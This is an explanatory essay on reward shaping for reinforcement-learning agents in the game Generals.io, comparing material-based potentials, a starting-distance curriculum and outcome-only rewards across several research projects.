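In the browser game Generals.io, two players each start with one cell, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. A player wins immediately by moving a large enough army onto the enemy general, so even a player who holds most of the map can lose on the next move. Players see only their own cells and the cells around them, plus the opponent's total land and army, so they have to find the enemy general first.

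Land and castles matter because they produce armies. A player's general and castles each produce one unit every two turns, and each ordinary cell the player owns produces one every 50 turns. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 units. If it takes 45, the castle needs 90 turns to replace them, and until then the capture leaves its owner with a smaller army. Arnold (2026), whose program came third in the first stage of a bot competition based on the game, describes this as a choice between a larger army later and safety now. An agent that earned a bonus for every cell or castle could easily spread its army too thin to protect its general.

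Researchers at Charles University in Prague have trained two strong Generals.io agents, the first with a material reward and the second with a reward only for the game's result.

### A potential built from ratios

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained a network to predict the moves in 16,320 recorded games involving strong players. They then improved it through self-play, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent soon settled into a strategy of gathering its army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off.

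Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, calls this style a local optimum. The agent's attacks worked well enough for training to keep reinforcing them, and it got little practice at slowly building a lead. In the invented chess example, by contrast, the agent stopped attacking because its early attacks failed.

Straka and Schmid responded by adding a potential for material:

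Φ = 0.3 φ_land + 0.3 φ_army + 0.4 φ_castle

Each part compares the two sides. For land, it is

φ_land = log(own land / enemy land) / log(maximum ratio)

where the maximum ratio is a constant that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The logarithm makes leads and deficits symmetrical, so having twice the enemy's land adds as much as having half of it subtracts. It also makes the two players' potentials exact opposites. If both double their land, neither earns anything, so two copies of the agent can't both profit by expanding in peace.

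The 2025 paper doesn't specify the potential at the end of the game. In a later account, Straka sets it to zero and uses no discounting, so the material rewards cancel over the whole game.

Forgetting that last step would have done less damage here than in the chess example, because the potential stays between −1 and 1. The game starts level, at a potential of zero, so a win with the worst possible material would have returned 1 − 1 = 0, and a loss with the best possible material would have returned −1 + 1 = 0. A loss could therefore never have earned more than a win, although the agent could still have traded some of its chance of winning for land.

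The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one, with a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. According to Straka, it expanded much more effectively and sometimes invested in a castle, which the unshaped agent never did.

That margin of error covers only the games between these two agents, and another pair of training runs might have produced a different gap. It is some reassurance that Straka reports versions with other weights also beat the unshaped agent comfortably. But against the imitation agent that both started from, the shaped agent did only slightly better, winning 73.6% of games compared with 68.8% for the unshaped one. Some of the 71.9% probably reflects how well the shaped agent handled one particular reckless opponent.

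The versions with other weights also played in visibly different styles. One expanded more, another hoarded its army, and another went for castles. In theory they all had the same best policy, because shaping rewards based on a potential don't change it. But none had trained long enough to reach that policy, so the weights still affected how they played.

Straka and Schmid then trained the agent against a pool of three earlier versions. The resulting agent, zero v3, reached the top 25 on the public ranking and won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest hand-written program. In one recorded game, it started capturing castles without reacting to an attack. This resembles the failure described in the textbook warning, and castles had the largest weight in the potential. But Straka and Schmid say such lapses were very rare and that the agent could also get stuck attacking or defending,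 so the reward may not have been the cause.

### Moving the generals closer together

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) started from a randomly initialized network and dropped the human games, the material reward and the pool of opponents. Their agent earned 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, again without discounting.

In the full game the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures the opposing general. Training therefore began with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart. Later stages used distances of 4 to 8, 6 to 13, 11 to 17, and finally 17 to 28 steps. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that played random moves.

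This starting-distance curriculum makes wins common from the beginning without adding a reward that the agent could pursue instead of winning. It can still teach bad habits, since an immediate attack makes much more sense from four steps away than from twenty. But the last stage uses the distances of the real game, where the agent loses if it keeps habits that no longer work.

Leaving out discounting matters in a game this long. The 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues replayed to check their simulator averaged about 390 turns. With a discount factor of 0.99, a win 390 turns away would be worth only 2% of its full value. Straka adds that discounting distorts play near the end, because a losing agent stalls to postpone its −1 when it should gamble on a comeback, and a winning agent takes needless risks to collect its 1 sooner.

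The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors. From April to June 2026 it played on the public ladder under two account names, and one or the other ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings. The researchers also recalculated everyone's ratings from about 174,000 games. The agent again came first, but its lead was statistically clear only when they used ratings that change slowly.

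By 20 September, the agent had beaten one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. If the agent and the second player were equally strong, the agent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time. The agent also won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, and its one loss was due to a connection failure.

### What the 22–1 score can't show

The score against zero v3 might seem to settle whether shaping was a mistake, but the two agents differed in many other ways:

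| | 2025 agent | 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Result and material potential | Result only |
| Starting point | Imitation of human games | Random network |
| Opponents | Pool of three earlier versions | Itself |
| Starting distance | Full game | Raised in five stages |
| Network | Convolutional, mostly frozen during self-play | Transformer, trained throughout |
| Self-play training | 36 processor-hours | 672 processor-hours |

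(A convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring cells, while a transformer can relate distant parts of the map directly.)

The amount of experience differed even more than the processor time. The first agent learned from about 143 million samples of play. By the published settings, the second had trained on about 40 billion turns by the time the researchers chose which version to deploy. They had rewritten the game to run entirely on graphics processors because the old simulator produced games too slowly to keep the processor busy. The second agent also learned only from the quarter of its moves whose outcomes differed most from its predictions, and it played with a running average of its network weights. Any of these changes could have contributed to the 22 wins.

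### The same agent with and without shaping

Straka and colleagues ran a separate experiment, with a smaller network and an 18-by-18 board, in which only the reward differed. They trained four agents on the game's result alone and four on the result plus a potential-based shaping reward. All eight agents used the curriculum, so the experiment measures the effect of adding shaping to the curriculum and doesn't test whether shaping could replace it.

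The potential used the two sides' armies, a and a′, and their land, l and l′:

Φ = 0.3 × log(a/a′)/log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(l/l′)/log 1.3

Both fractions were capped at −1 and 1, so an agent got the full 0.3 for army once it had 60% more units than the enemy, and the full 0.3 for land once it had 30% more cells. The potential was zero at the end of the game, so even an agent with the largest possible lead earned 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for capturing the enemy general. This avoids the problem in the chess example, where checkmate could earn a negative reward.

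Castles didn't count toward the potential in this version. If each side has 300 units and the agent spends 45 on a castle, its potential falls by about 0.10, and the agent regains this only as its army recovers.

The researchers compared the agents using Elo ratings, which turn a difference in strength into an expected score. If one player is rated D points above another, its expected share of the points is

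1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of zero means 50%, 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. The average results were:

| Training time | Lead of the shaped agents | Win rate implied by the ratings | Win rate in direct games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 149 points | 70% | 75% |
| 48 hours | 93 points | 63% | 65% |

The last two columns differ because the researchers fitted the ratings to games among 104 saved versions of the eight agents, not only to games between the pairs being compared. The same formula converts the 71.9% win rate from 2025 to about 163 points, close to the 24-hour lead here.

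The shaped agents were slightly behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training, or about seven hours. The generals were only a few steps apart at that stage, so an agent could win before land made much difference, and rewards for land may have been a distraction. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

Between 2,500 and 6,000 rounds, each of the four shaped agents was ahead of the unshaped agent with the same random seed. If shaping made no difference, all four would be ahead at a given point about one time in 16. When training stopped after 48 hours, the shaped agents led by an average of 93 points, but no pair was close to that average. In two pairs the shaped agent still led, by 152 and 219 points. In the other two it was 2 points ahead and 1 point behind, so shaping seems to have given only a head start.

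An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. Averaged over three runs, training with the shaped reward became unstable late in the runs, while training on the result alone went smoothly. Straka and colleagues argued that shaping biased the agent towards positions that were rich in material but not necessarily winning. If the final potential was zero in those runs too, the reward itself had no such bias, and any harm must have come from the learning process. The four-run comparison found no harm on average within 48 hours. The shrinking lead could be an early sign of trouble for the shaped agents, or the unshaped agents may have been catching up.

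The strongest agent used 14 times as much processor time as each of these four runs, with a larger network and bigger boards, so we can't tell from the runs which reward would work better at that scale. The researchers also don't report how much land or army the shaped agents held in the games they lost, so we can't tell from the ratings whether any of them collected more than helped them win.

### Penalties that made both sides wait

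In *MiniHedgemony*, a Stanford student project, Wang and Soatto tested extra rewards that don't cancel. They built a 20-turn game of attack and defence, loosely based on a defence-planning game from the research institute RAND. In the standard version, agents trained on the game's own scoring rules. Other versions penalized bad outcomes more heavily or penalized the agent for its actions.

Later agents reliably beat earlier ones over about 50 generations of training with the game's own scoring. With the penalties, many games ran out of time. In several of the failed runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of forcing a decisive result.

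An invented example shows why such penalties can have this effect. Suppose waiting earns 0, and an attack earns 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Attacking is then worthwhile when it succeeds more than half the time. If a failure costs 2 instead, and every attack costs a further 0.1, an attack with a success rate of q returns

q − 2(1 − q) − 0.1 = 3q − 2.1

The agent now attacks only when q is above 0.7. If one side gains 1 whenever the other loses 2, each fight also lowers the two agents' combined return, which is highest if they never fight.

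The project is weak evidence about how often this happens. Wang and Soatto don't give the size of the penalties, and the agents trained with them never became stable enough for a proper comparison of their play. The penalties also discouraged action, which a capture bonus encourages. The project shows that a reward can lead to passive play even if it gives nothing for material, but we can infer little from it about rewards for land or armies.

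### When the risk is worth taking

The Generals.io results favour using a material potential when a designer has about a day to train on one processor. With two days, the benefit depended on the random seed. The unshaped agent's later success shows that a designer with enough computing power can do without shaping in this game. That success doesn't show that removing the potential made the agent stronger, and the researchers' two direct comparisons of the rewards disagree. The earlier comparison favoured training on the game's result alone, but in the later one the shaped agents were still ahead on average when training ended.

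An agent trained only on results learns from one outcome per game, so the computing power it needs depends partly on how long games last. At 390 turns per game, the first agent's 143 million samples would amount to about 370,000 games, and the second agent's 40 billion turns to about 100 million. If games were ten times as long, the same number of turns would contain a tenth as many outcomes. The curriculum makes early games short, so the agent gets more outcomes from the same number of turns. It requires that the designer can set up positions close to a win, which is easy on a Generals.io map and also possible in chess, where training could begin with simple endgames.

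The form of the reward matters even when computing power is scarce. Both Generals.io potentials measured the agent's lead over its opponent, had an upper limit and, according to Straka, returned to zero at the end of the game. A fixed bonus for every captured cell would have none of these properties, and an agent could collect it repeatedly by losing land and retaking it.
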